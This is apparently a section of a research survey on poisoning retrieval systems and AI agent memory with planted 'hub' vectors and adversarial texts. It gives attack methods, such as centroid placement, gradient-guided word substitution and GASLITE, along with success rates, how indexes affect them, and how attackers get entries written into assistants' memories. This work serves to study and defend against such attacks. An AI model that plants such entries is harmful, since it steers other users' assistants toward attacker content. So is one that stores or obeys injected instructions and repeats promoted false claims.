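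An earlier version of the paper compared the two designs in stores of 100,000 vectors. When planted vectors made up 1% of the store, those at the global centroid took about 30% of the top ten places, and those at 100 cluster centroids took about 80%. The latest version uses larger collections and reports lower figures for the cluster design. Under exact search, which compares the query with every stored vector, occupancy ranges from 30% to 77%, depending on the collection and the embedding model. The earlier abstract also cites 99.85%, but that is the best-case retrieval success, not occupancy.

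The latest version also reports how occupancy rises with the planted share. Natural Questions, the third collection, consists of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Planted share | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41.3% | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| 0.5% | 69.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% |
| 1.0% | 77.0% | 54.9% | 52.9% |
| 1.5% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 53.3% |

Growth almost stops at 1%, apparently because a result list has only ten places. Most clusters in these tests held between 500 and 1,000 vectors, so a 1% share put about five to ten planted vectors at each centroid. Once the nearest centroid has about ten copies, adding more there cannot fill any more places, and the remaining places go to genuine items that are closer to the query than the centroid is.

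The positions therefore determine where the curve levels off, and more copies would not raise it. On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, nearly half of the top ten results were still genuine passages. An attacker could try more or better positions, but in the earlier tests adding clusters helped little once there were about 100.

Occupancy also depends on the distance measure. In the earlier tests on 100,000 vectors, switching from cosine similarity to Euclidean distance raised occupancy on MS MARCO from 80.5% to 97.1%. Cosine similarity in effect scales every vector to the same length, which removes part of the centroid's advantage, but evidently not all of it.

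### How much of the store the attacker must see

Li and colleagues describe four levels of access:

- The attacker exports every vector in the target database.
- The attacker exports only some of them and estimates the centroids from the sample.
- The attacker downloads a public data set that comes with ready-made embeddings, adds planted vectors and distributes the altered version.
- The attacker has no data from the target, but embeds a collection on a similar subject and uses its centroids.

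The same paper reports that vector databases commonly encrypt their disks and network connections but return readable vectors through the normal query interface. Someone with permission to search the store may therefore be able to export all its vectors.

By the formula for the sampled mean, 100 exported vectors are enough to locate the global centroid to within 1% of the total variance, however large the store is. Locating cluster centroids takes more vectors because each cluster needs its own sample. An attacker who copies 10 vectors from each of 10,000 clusters has to export 100,000 vectors, and each estimate is off by about 10% of its cluster's variance.

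A variant of the attack does not use the stored vectors. The attacker instead embeds public queries, such as questions from research data sets, and places the planted vectors among them. This worked well on 10 of 14 collections. The exceptions were the four mentioned earlier, where queries and documents nearly coincided and genuine items surrounded the planted ones. Results would probably be similarly weak in any store whose items look like the queries, such as a list of frequently asked questions.

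A centroid of stored items has the opposite weakness: it is retrieved less often when queries lie far from the items. An early test of the Black-Hole Attack may illustrate this. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with text and pictures, the planted vectors took only 33% of the top ten places. Zhang and colleagues, who aimed at the queries, got a single image into the top ten for 99% of captions, but the collections and models differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

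An attacker who has no vectors from the target still needs access to the right embedding model, and the version matters too. Li and colleagues embedded the same queries with two versions of one model and searched a single store with both. The two top-ten lists shared 48% to 64% of their items for BGE but none for GTE, whose design had changed between versions. A centroid computed with the wrong version of GTE would presumably be useless.

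### What a 1% share means in numbers

A planted share of 1% sounds small, but in a large collection it is a great many records:

| Store | Items | 1% of the store |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO v2 | 138 million | 1.38 million |
| MS MARCO | 9 million | 90,000 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Samples in the earlier version | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| An agent's memory with 100 entries | 100 | 1 |

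Li and colleagues ran tests on collections as large as MS MARCO v2, but at that scale uploading the records becomes harder for the attacker than placing their vectors. An operator might overlook a few hundred odd records, but would be less likely to miss more than a million new ones clustered at a few positions.

Dividing occupancy by the planted share measures influence per planted item, or how often a planted item appears relative to an average one. At a 1% share, this ratio cannot exceed 100, the value when planted items fill every place. On MS MARCO, the planted vectors appeared 55 times as often as average at a 1% share and 152 times as often at 0.1%. The single image hub made up 0.02% of its collection and held 9.9% of the top ten places, so it appeared about 495 times as often as average.

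The two attacks score similarly on this measure. On HotpotQA, at a share of 0.1%, the Black-Hole vectors reached 413 times the average. But the attacks differ in reach, which the measure doesn't capture. The image hub appeared in the top ten for 99% of queries, while each of the 90,000 Black-Hole vectors in MS MARCO appeared for about 0.006% of them. Each of those vectors is a hub for only a small neighbourhood, so universal coverage requires the whole set.

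Vectors planted at the global centroid lie at almost the same point, and each result list holds only ten vectors. Ten planted vectors should therefore do nearly as well as the 1,000 that filled about 30% of the places in the smaller stores. By that estimate, each of the ten would appear in roughly 30% of result lists. The cluster design fills more places in total, but an attacker who can plant only a few vectors would do better with the global centroid.

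The figures for the global centroid support the earlier point that a single vector has its best chance in a small store. With 100 stored passages and Euclidean distance, Li and colleagues found that the global centroid was closer to the query than any stored passage in 99% of cases. With 100,000 passages, this fell to between 39% and 66%. One planted vector in a memory of 100 entries might therefore come first for most requests. However, the passages came from an encyclopaedia and covered unrelated subjects. The memories of an assistant like Ruth's concern one person and a few recurring tasks, so a request about an invoice may have several close matches that outrank the centroid.

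### Who can store a raw vector

Habler and colleagues assume that a hub attacker can write to the database, has a sample of likely queries and knows the embedding model. The Black-Hole Attack does not require sample queries, but it requires stronger write access because the attacker must supply the vector as well as the text.

Databases accept vectors supplied directly. *Embedding and Index Poisoning*, an entry in the threat catalogue of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes attackers who insert malicious vectors through the interfaces that applications use to load data. Employees with the right credentials can use these interfaces, and so can an intruder with a stolen key. Someone who emails Ruth cannot, because her assistant passes text to the memory system, which computes the vector itself.

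Ready-made data sets offer outsiders a more plausible route. Platforms such as Hugging Face host data sets that already include embeddings, and Li and colleagues point out that users often load them without checking that the vectors match the texts. A company might import one into a knowledge base that its agents search, but this route would rarely reach a personal memory, which is built mainly from the agent's own sessions.

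Anyone who can write raw vectors to an agent's memory can usually add ordinary false memories too, and may be able to edit or delete real ones. A hub would still have advantages for such an attacker, who would not need to guess what the user will ask or change any existing entries.

If the memory system embeds images directly, an attacker could plant an altered image without access to the database, by emailing it or publishing it on a page that the agent visits. But an assistant that stores a written description of the image will compute the embedding from that description. The altered pixels then have no direct effect on the vector, and the attacker must again control it through words.

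## Writing a text whose embedding is a hub

Most outsiders can supply only text. Someone who emails Ruth chooses the words, and the embedding model maps them to a vector. The best position for that vector is still the centroid of her likely requests, which an attacker can estimate as before, but it is hard to find words that the model maps there.

Words cannot be changed in tiny steps as pixels can, because there is nothing halfway between "invoice" and "ticket". Many embedding models build on BERT, a language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words). These tokens form about 10²²⁴ different sequences of length 50, far too many to try one by one. Even so, the embeddings of these sequences are separate points, and there may be none near the centroid.

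### Replacing words with the help of gradients

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, adapted HotFlip, an earlier method for misleading text classifiers, to attack document search. They look for a text a with the highest possible average similarity to m sample queries:

maximise (1/m) Σᵢ E(qᵢ) · E(a)

Similarity here is the dot product, which, unlike the cosine, does not divide by the lengths of the vectors.

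The search starts from an ordinary passage and improves it one token at a time. Inside the model, each token t has an input vector e(t). For a chosen position in the passage, the attacker calculates the gradient g, the direction in which a small movement of that input vector would raise the average similarity fastest. Replacing t with another token t′ then changes the similarity by roughly

(e(t′) − e(t)) · g.

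One gradient is enough to rank every word in the vocabulary as a possible replacement. The ranking is approximate because the gradient is only accurate for small changes to a word's vector, and replacing the word can change the vector a lot. So the program computes the true similarity for the top-ranked words and keeps a replacement only if it raises the similarity.

Zhong and colleagues ran 5,000 such steps for each 50-token passage. To make several passages, they divided the sample queries into clusters and wrote one for each cluster. The passages were strings of unrelated words.

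### Success on unseen questions

They inserted these passages among the 2.7 million of Natural Questions and searched with questions they had not used to make them. Two years later, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives retrieval success in the top 20, with the original figure first and the rerun second.

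| Embedding model | 1 planted passage | 50 planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% / 48.4% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several data sets | 0.0% / 0.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% / 0.0% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

Zhong and colleagues found that Contriever retrieved a single adversarial passage, in a collection of 2.7 million, for most questions, so a text can be a universal hub. A single passage had almost no effect on ANCE and DPR. They needed 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the collection, to reach at least half of the questions with every model.

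The rerun confirmed most of the results, but not those for Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever with further training on MS MARCO. The original paper seems to understate the danger for this model. The second team suspected a typing error, but a single misprint would not explain why all six of the original figures for the model, across two collections, are lower than the rerun's.

The planted passages also worked on subjects they were not made for. Fifty passages made from Natural Questions with Contriever were retrieved for 94% of the questions in a financial collection and 97% of those from the forum Quora. The passages did not transfer to other embedding models. Zhong and colleagues measured a success rate below 0.5% even between Contriever and Contriever-ms, and most transfers in the rerun scored 0.0%. Passages made for Contriever also had no effect on BM25, a search method that ranks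 documents by the words they share with the query.

Li and colleagues also cut the attack's time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of queries with its mean embedding. A text's dot product with the mean embedding equals its average dot product with the queries in the batch.

### Why Contriever is a special case

The reproduction team also tested an attacker who knows no queries and instead aims the passages at centroids of the stored documents. With planted passages making up 0.01% of the collection, the attack still had a top-20 success rate of over 80% against both versions of Contriever. One of the two collections held only 8,674 documents, so 0.01% amounts to about one passage. The same attack barely affected DPR or the newer Dragon+.

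Vector length explains this. The vectors of passages planted against Contriever averaged 8.51 in length, compared with 1.69 for normal documents. Under the dot product, a vector five times as long as a normal document's needs only a fifth of the cosine to get the same score. If the best genuine document has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, the planted one scores higher with any cosine above 0.16. Against Dragon+, the planted vectors were only 8% longer than normal ones.

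Most memory stores use cosine similarity, which removes this advantage. The Contriever figures are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do to an agent's memory, although researchers have often used that model. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, also found that dot-product models were more vulnerable overall and that Contriever was unusually vulnerable.

### Hubs for one topic and hubs for everything

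Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, improves the search by replacing several tokens per round, averaging the gradient over slightly different versions of the text, and checking that the finished text splits back into the same tokens. Different token sequences can spell the same string, so the embedding model may split the text into tokens other than the ones the attacker chose and produce a different embedding. This mismatch weakened the older attack so much that on one model, E5, pasting the target query into the passage worked better.

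They tested nine embedding models on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Every planted passage opened with a fixed message from the attacker, followed by 100 tokens chosen by the program. Retrieval success in the top ten depended mainly on how varied the target queries were:

- For a single known query, one passage came first every time, on all nine models.
- For unseen queries about one of eight concepts, such as Harry Potter, ten passages (about 0.0001% of the collection) reached more than half on six of the nine models.
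- For unseen queries of every kind, one passage reached 0%. With 100 passages, success rose to between 5% and 20% for most models.

Topic hubs also worked outside the collection used to make them. Ben-Tov and Sharif put the ten Harry Potter passages, made from web search queries, into a chat application that held the seven novels. The application cut the text into new pieces before embedding it. A planted passage still reached the top three for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% for the attacker's message alone.

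In another test, the planted passages competed with advertisements for real phones. Ten passages for an invented brand reached the top ten for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone, while ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached it.

### What is lost between the vector and the text

Text attacks on varied queries might fail because no text's embedding lies close enough to the ideal vector, or because even the ideal vector would attract too few queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif separated these explanations by inserting the ideal vectors themselves, one at the centroid of each cluster of queries. In the topic test with ten passages, GASLITE's texts achieved most of the ideal vectors' success on every model, so better wording could have added only a little. For queries of every kind, where one well-placed passage covers too few queries, they estimated from ideal vectors that success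 would keep rising as the number of planted passages grew to 1,000 and beyond.

Pathak and Sharma measured the loss directly by searching for 32-token texts whose BGE embeddings would match the vectors of ideal topic hubs. The texts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.864 with their targets. Their tokens were valid but did not form readable sentences.

An altered image comes about equally close to the centre. In the ImageBind experiment of the previous section, the average similarity to the captions was 0.392 for the hub and 0.454 for the captions' exact centre. The cosine between the hub and the centre is the ratio of these values, 0.863.

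However, a cosine of about 0.86 is a weaker result in BGE than in ImageBind, because BGE's embeddings all point in similar directions. In the version that Pathak and Sharma attacked, the centroid of one topic's queries has an average cosine of 0.860 with the centroid of all queries. A text whose cosine with its target is 0.864 may therefore be about as far from that target as one topic's centroid is from the overall centroid. In ImageBind, an image and an unrelated caption have a similarity close to zero, so 0.863 is much harder to reach.

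Texts can get closer than this to some targets. On the MiniLM model, whose embeddings are spread more evenly, GASLITE's passages reached a cosine similarity of 0.974 with individual queries, while the attacker's message alone scored 0.016. But a query's embedding is known to be reachable because the query itself produces it, whereas a centroid is an average and may not be the embedding of any text.

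### Searching among embeddings instead of words

An attacker can also gradually alter the embeddings of a document's tokens and convert the result back into text, instead of swapping words one at a time. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn token embeddings back into text, with about 99% of tokens correct. They then altered the embeddings so that the document's words changed but its overall embedding stayed almost the same. The attack uses no queries and produces nonsensical text whose embedding is close to an existing document's.

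In tests on six collections, the imitation of a query's top document reached the top ten for 32% to 50% of queries. Word substitution did better on all six, reaching the top ten for 45% to 77%, though the two methods were about level in the top 50. Imitation took about two minutes per document, on average a quarter of the time word substitution took. Its texts had a perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, of 159 to 522, compared with more than 6,000 for word substitution.

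The method is less suited to making a universal hub, because it copies the position of a real document, and hardly any real documents lie near the centre. To attack a whole collection, the researchers therefore divided it into clusters and imitated the document nearest to each centroid. Success generally rose with the number of clusters, at about the same rate as for word substitution.

### The price of readable text

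A string of random words in Ruth's memory would look odd to anyone who read it. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) tried to produce hubs that read like normal prose. A language model writes the text token by token, proposing several continuations at each step. The program keeps those that score well on similarity to the target queries and that a language model also rates as readable. The attacker needs only the embeddings that the target model returns, not its internal values.

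They targeted questions about ten companies and products, planted a few passages for each, and searched MS MARCO. They compared their method with BEAST, a similar search method that favours predictable words but does not check readability.

| Top-ten retrieval success | Contriever | GTE-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | 60.8% | 41.0% |
| Less readable text (BEAST) | 67.0% | 41.0% |

By this comparison, readable passages score between zero and six percentage points lower than unreadable ones. The gap from the strongest unreadable text is probably larger. GASLITE reached 100% of topic queries on Contriever with a single passage, although its topics were different and its passages much longer. Simply asking GPT-4o for a passage that mentioned the company's name many times produced one that reached the top ten for only 8% of questions on Contriever, so most of the readable passages' success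 comes from the guided search.

The readable passages mention the target brand repeatedly, which looks natural in a text about that brand. A universal hub would have to be close to questions on unrelated subjects and still make sense. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a text can do both, and their readable texts transferred poorly between embedding models.

### One text that matches most images

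The clearest example of a single hub text comes from retrieval with images as queries. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) looked for one caption that CLIP and similar models would rate highly for almost any picture. They averaged the embeddings of many images, each scaled to length 1, and trained a model to turn that average into text. They then improved the best result one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position, without using gradients. For one model, a 23-token text took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs.

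They had already found such a text for COMET, a system that scores translations. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text* (2026), they report that one fixed text scored higher than translations that a general translation model produced for each sentence.

The CLIP hub text was gibberish, but on all ten models it scored higher than the human caption for more than half of the images in MSCOCO, a standard collection. On one model it did so for 90% of them. That share fell to 41% on a collection with less familiar content, so part of the effect depends on knowing what the images look like.

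In a search, the hub has to outscore every caption in the collection, not just one, so its effect is smaller. For the worst-affected of five models, adding the hub text to MSCOCO reduced the share of images for which a correct caption ranked first from 70.4% to 41.1%. This model was also the most accurate of the five without the hub. The other four lost between 4.6 and 7.5 percentage points. Adding a randomly chosen caption had no such effect.

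Deguchi and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that the search had moved the hub text out of the region of ordinary texts and towards the centre of the images. The altered images in the previous section crossed the gap between text and image embeddings in the opposite direction.

### Why text usually needs more passages

The CLIP result shows that a single text can attract a large share of queries even though words are discrete. The gap between image and text embeddings probably matters more, because it keeps genuine items far from the queries. When queries and stored items are both text, a good answer already lies close to its question, and a passage placed centrally among all the questions has to be even closer to outrank it. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their image hubs ranked first less often when the queries were also images.

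The collections also differ in size and variety. The image hubs competed with 5,000 images, while GASLITE's passages competed with 8.8 million texts on every subject. In the test with bird photographs, where queries and stored items were of the same kind, one image still reached the top ten for most queries. But all the photographs showed birds, so that image was closer to a topic hub than to a universal one.

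Recent embedding models are still vulnerable to topic hubs. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked Qwen3-Embedding, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella, two of which build on large language models. Attacks on a single known query succeeded again. In the topic test, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average older model, and Stella was slightly more robust. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not repeat the test with queries of every kind on these three models, so it is still unknown whether one text could be a universal hub for current models. That attack failed on most older models and on Dragon+, which suggests that a universal hub would be difficult to create in a large collection.

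A newer model is not necessarily safer. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among models that use cosine similarity, more anisotropic ones tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because their query embeddings point in a narrow range of directions that a few passages can cover. They leave open whether anisotropy is the cause. Pathak and Sharma compared topic centroids across five models and found that E5 and GTE were the most anisotropic and the smaller MiniLM was the least.

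The topic results are the better guide for Ruth's assistant, because her requests concern invoices, supplies and travel, a much narrower range than the questions people type into a search engine. Her store also has only 20 memories that could outrank an attacker's passage. A few such passages, or even one, might be retrieved for most of her requests. However, none of these experiments used a store as small as hers, and the attacker would still have to know which embedding model her assistant uses.

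## Whether an approximate index finds the planted item

The third premise is that the index search finds the planted item. An exact search always finds an item that ranks high enough, but it is slow in a large store. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured search times over 500,000 documents: 70.5 milliseconds per query for exact search and 0.7 milliseconds for a common approximate index. The approximate index is faster because it examines only part of the store, so it may miss the planted item.

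### How three common indexes search

An inverted file (IVF) sorts the stored vectors into clusters and keeps a list for each cluster. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, explain how this works in Faiss, a search toolkit from Meta. The search compares the query with the centroid of every cluster, opens the few nearest lists, and compares the query with the vectors in them. With N vectors in K lists of equal size, of which the search opens P, the number of comparisons is

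K + P × N / K.

A search makes the fewest comparisons when K = √(PN), where K is the number of lists, P is the number of lists opened, and N is the number of vectors. For a million vectors and 16 open lists, that means 4,000 lists and 8,000 comparisons instead of a million.

An approximate index cannot return a planted item from a list it does not open. It will probably open the list containing a vector planted at a cluster's centroid, because a query near that vector is also near the list's centroid. It is more likely to miss a single vector planted at the centre of the whole store. That vector lies in only one list, which may not be among the 16 nearest lists that the search opens when the query is far from the centre.

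Product quantisation saves memory by cutting each vector into pieces and replacing every piece with the closest entry in a small table of typical pieces. A vector of 768 numbers normally takes up 3,072 bytes, but it takes up only 64 bytes if it is cut into 64 pieces and each table has 256 entries. The search compares the query with these approximations, so an item can rank higher or lower than it should. Central items may be misranked more than others, because the tables come from real vectors and hardly any real vectors lie near the centre. Some systems correct such mistakes by recalculating the exact similarities for a shortlist. Product quantisation is often combined with clustered lists, a combination called IVF-PQ.

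Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, introduced HNSW, now the most popular index for medium-sized collections. It is a graph in which each item has links to a limited number of others nearby. The bottom layer contains every item, and each higher layer contains a much smaller random selection. A search has four steps:

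1. It starts at a fixed item in the top layer and moves along links towards the query until no link leads closer.
2. It drops to the next layer, continues from the same item, and repeats this until it reaches the bottom.
3. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best items found so far. It takes the closest item whose links it has not yet followed and compares the query with the items they lead to.
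4. When it has followed the links of every item on the list, it returns the top k.

The length of the list, called ef, sets how widely the search looks. Chen and colleagues used 128 in most tests.

The index finds a new item's neighbours with the same kind of search and links the item in both directions with up to M of them in each layer. Malkov and Yashunin recommend an M between 5 and 48. To spread the links out, their rule skips any candidate that is closer to a chosen neighbour than to the new item. The same rule removes links from an item that has too many.

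A planted item is hard to reach if its neighbours drop their links to it. A central position makes it easier to reach, because many later items will find it nearby and link to it, but immediately after insertion it has at most M incoming links per layer, however central it is. Planting several near-identical vectors also helps, since a search that reaches one can find the others through the links between them.

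### Two findings that seem to conflict

Li and colleagues tested their Black-Hole Attack, which plants vectors at cluster centroids, with exact search and three approximate indexes. Planted vectors made up 1% of the collection. The table shows how much of the top ten results they filled with the Contriever model.

| Collection | Exact | HNSW | IVF | IVF-PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.97% | 80.86% | 79.98% | 75.36% |
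| MS MARCO | 54.87% | 58.36% | 57.00% | 55.28% |
| Natural Questions | 52.91% | 55.32% | 54.44% | 51.67% |

They repeated the test with two other embedding models. In all nine combinations of model and collection, occupancy was higher than with exact search, by 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points with HNSW and by 1.1 to 3.0 points with IVF. With IVF-PQ, it ranged from 5.1 points lower than with exact search to 0.5 points higher.

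Approximate search returned more planted vectors than exact search. Exact search gives the true top ten, so the extra planted vectors must have taken the places of genuine items that HNSW or IVF missed. Most of the items the indexes missed were genuine.

Most changes to the index settings made little difference to the attack. On HotpotQA, occupancy stayed within about 10% of its value under exact search across a wide range of HNSW settings, and the IVF results were similarly stable. Only extreme compression, with each vector cut into 48 pieces, lowered occupancy noticeably, to about 50%, and it also made ordinary searches less accurate. With 64 or more pieces, the attack kept its strength.

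Chen and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of attack. They tested Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier method that rewrites existing documents so that a search returns them for questions on one topic. For the questions used to prepare the documents, retrieval success was 8.6 points lower with HNSW than with exact search in a collection of 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower in a collection of a million. The trend was the same for questions not used to prepare them.

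Differences between the planted items probably explain the conflict. Each Black-Hole vector lies in the middle of a cluster, close to many stored items, and usually has several near-copies beside it, so a search that comes near the cluster is likely to find one of them. The Topic-FlipRAG documents are few, and each has its own wording. They are rewritten to be close to certain questions, but there may not be many stored documents that are close to them and link to them. An exact search finds such a document if it scores well enough, but HNSW also has to reach it through links.

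Li and colleagues planted 90,000 vectors in MS MARCO, while Chen and colleagues planted 40 or 60 documents on each topic. Forty documents make up 0.004% of a collection of a million. With so few planted items, a query can retrieve none of them because the index missed just one.

Neither team tested the other's items, so this explanation is an inference from how the index works. Li and colleagues compared indexes only for vectors planted at the centroids of stored items. Vectors planted among likely queries may have fewer genuine neighbours, and HNSW might not reach them as easily.

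### How much of the loss comes from the size of the collection

The index is only part of what makes a large collection hard to attack. With 40 planted documents and HNSW, Topic-FlipRAG's retrieval success on unseen questions fell from 93.7% in a collection of 10,000 documents to 9.2% in one of 500,000. PoisonedRAG, which writes documents for individual questions, fell from 90.8% to 9.6% when the collection grew from 10,000 to 100,000 documents.

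Topic-FlipRAG lost 84.5 points, about ten times the 8.6-point gap between HNSW and exact search at 500,000 documents. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so subtracting one from the other would give only an estimate. But even with another 8.6 points from exact search, success on the unseen questions would have been only about 18%.

Most of the loss therefore comes from competition with genuine documents. A larger collection contains more of them on the same topic, and some would outrank the planted ones even with exact search.

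The Black-Hole Attack avoids much of this loss by planting more vectors as the collection grows. On the 138 million documents of MS MARCO v2, its occupancy was 64.0%, higher than on the smaller MS MARCO. Li and colleagues also tested adding genuine vectors from other collections after the attack. When these equaled half the original store, occupancy fell by about 1% on MS MARCO and from about 77% to 33% on HotpotQA.

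### Planted documents that lead to one another

Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for large HNSW collections. The planted documents all promote the same product or practice, such as payday loans for managing debt. A few cover the topic broadly, and each of the others suits one group of likely questions. The documents are similar enough for the index to link many of them to each other, so a search that reaches one can go on to others.

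The attacker writes ordinary text without seeing users' questions or knowing which embedding model the target system uses. The main tests covered eight topics, with 5,000 machine-written requests for advice on each. The system retrieved five documents from a Wikipedia collection, and the language model Llama 3.1-8B wrote the answers.

| Documents in the collection | Retrieval success, 40 / 60 planted | Behaviour success, 40 / 60 planted |
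|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 88.7% / 89.6% | 41.3% / 42.7% |
| 1 million | 78.1% / 79.4% | 32.8% / 34.4% |
| 2 million | 72.5% / 74.0% | 29.5% / 31.3% |

Behaviour success means that the answer adopted the false claim or recommended what the documents promoted. In the largest collection, the two earlier attacks had a retrieval success of at most 6%. With a second language model, Qwen3-30B, behaviour success in that collection was 26% to 28%. Without retrieved documents, both models mentioned the promoted item in fewer than 1% of answers, so the planted text clearly caused the recommendations.

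The behaviour figures may be slightly too high. Chen and colleagues counted successes by matching keywords, which gave a success rate of 35.8% on a sample of 4,000 answers, compared with 33.6% when GPT-4o judged the same answers. Real questions from public data sets, of which there were only about 77 per topic, were harder to attack than machine-written ones. With two million documents, retrieval success on the real questions was 59% to 61% and behaviour success was 24% to 26%.

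Competition from other documents still affected retrieval. In collections of two million documents from a single field, 40 planted documents had a 48% retrieval success rate among medical abstracts, 49% among company filings and 93% among environmental health texts. A specialised collection is therefore not always harder to attack than Wikipedia.

The documents also worked with two embedding models other than the default, with retrieval success of 60% and 66% in the two-million-document Wikipedia collection. The word strings described in the previous section, by contrast, almost never transferred between models. Fluent text that matches a question by its meaning probably transfers better because different models capture much of the same meaning.

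To measure what the links contributed, Chen and colleagues compared the full set with one that lacked the broad documents. Under exact search, the full set's retrieval success was only 0.4 to 0.7 points higher. Under HNSW, the links added a further 8.6 to 8.9 points with a narrow search (ef = 16), but less than one point with a wide search (ef = 256). Most of the attack's success therefore comes from covering many kinds of question, and the links matter mainly when the search examines few items.

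Chen and colleagues call the broad documents "Hubs" because they connect the others, but they are not hubs in the sense of high k-occurrence. In the researchers' test, a k-occurrence threshold that flagged about 0.7% of genuine documents flagged none of the planted ones. The attack reaches most questions on a topic because it plants dozens of documents, each retrieved for some of the questions. It therefore shows that poisoning can succeed in a large HNSW collection, but not that a single universal hub would.

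Other common protections also had limited effect. Rewording the users' questions lowered retrieval success by about one point on average. Reranking 50 candidates with a second model lowered behaviour success by three to five points. A filter for unusual wording would have had to discard a quarter of the genuine documents to catch half of the planted ones.

### Hubs as highways through the graph

HNSW's upper layers are meant to bring a search quickly to the right region. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024) removed those layers and found that, on high-dimensional data, the bottom layer alone was just as fast and accurate. They suggest that natural hubs already do the same job, because many items link to hubs and hubs link to one another, so searches travel quickly through the hubs before moving to the query's neighbourhood.

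To test this, they counted how often searches visited each item and labelled the most visited 1% or 5% as hubs. In most data sets, hubs linked to one another more often than chance would predict. Searches visited hubs most often in the first 5% to 10% of steps. With Euclidean distance, visits became more concentrated on a few items as the number of dimensions grew.

The pattern was weaker for cosine similarity. Visits were not dramatically concentrated in random data with up to 1,536 dimensions, but in embeddings of MS MARCO queries, a few items received orders of magnitude more visits than the rest. Tests on random vectors may therefore understate the effect in real text.

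A highway would give an attacker only limited help, because a search can visit an item without returning it. HNSW calculates the visited item's similarity to the query and drops the item from its list if enough others score higher. If the attacker's item lies on a highway, most searches will probably consider it, as an exact search always does, but it still has to outrank the genuine items. This fits the measurements by Chen and colleagues, in which better links helped a narrow search but made almost no difference to a wide one.

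These experiments also do not show that the most visited items are the most often retrieved. Munyampirwa and colleagues did not calculate k-occurrence, because comparing every pair of items would have taken too long. Items inserted early might also become highways simply because they have had more time to collect links. Insertion order explained up to 25% of the variation in visits in random data under cosine similarity, but at most 0.5% in the five real benchmark collections.

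Planting an item early therefore seems to offer little advantage. Chen and colleagues added their documents before the genuine ones, after them, or to an existing index, and retrieval success differed by at most 0.15 points.

### A memory small enough to search exactly

Douze and colleagues estimate that approximate search becomes important at around 10,000 vectors. An agent with a few hundred memories is far below that. Chen and colleagues found that exact search time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the store. At their measured speed, comparing a query with 500 memories would take less than a tenth of a millisecond, excluding fixed overhead.

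For such an agent, the choice of index offers no real protection. Even if Ruth's assistant used HNSW with a list of 128 items, the list could hold all 20 of its memories.

A small store also lacks most of the competing documents that weakened the attacks on large collections. In the smallest collection that Chen and colleagues tested, which had 10,000 documents, both earlier attacks reached over 90% of unseen questions. But those attacks used at least 40 planted documents, and someone who sends Ruth a single email may get only one item into her store.

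The index matters more if the assistant also searches a large shared collection, such as a supplier's product catalogue. Genuine texts could then outrank a single planted text, or the index could miss it, but a coordinated set of planted texts might still be retrieved for most questions on its topic.

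## Getting a hub into an agent's memory store

A search can only return what the memory system has stored, and many systems do not store outside text word for word. An attacker who emails Ruth needs her assistant to store something from the message, and the embedding of the stored version has to lie where the attacker intended.

### How outside content becomes a memory

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory:

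- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something and stores what the instruction dictates.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save useful information, and the agent judges which content qualifies.
- When the context window fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses the session into a summary and stores that.
- After finishing a task, the agent turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

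With an explicit instruction, the attacker largely controls the wording of the memory. In the other three channels, the agent's language model writes the entry, so the embedding is computed from the model's words instead of the attacker's.

Dash and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The table shows how often the attacker's instruction reached memory.

| Attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
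|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Command that takes effect after a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| False fact that fits the rule for saving information | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Task that the agent turns into a procedure | not applicable | 58.3% |

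Hermes has a looser rule for saving information and condenses its sessions sooner, and the authors say this is why its figures are higher. A paraphrase of the instruction counted as a success, so the table shows how often the meaning survived, not whether the text kept its position.

### What rewriting does to the embedding

*ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how two memory systems process new text. Mem0 uses a language model to extract notable facts from recent messages. It then finds the most similar existing memories, and the model decides whether to add the new fact, update an old memory, delete one or do nothing. A-Mem turns each exchange into a note with a description, keywords and tags. It then links the note to related notes and may revise them too.

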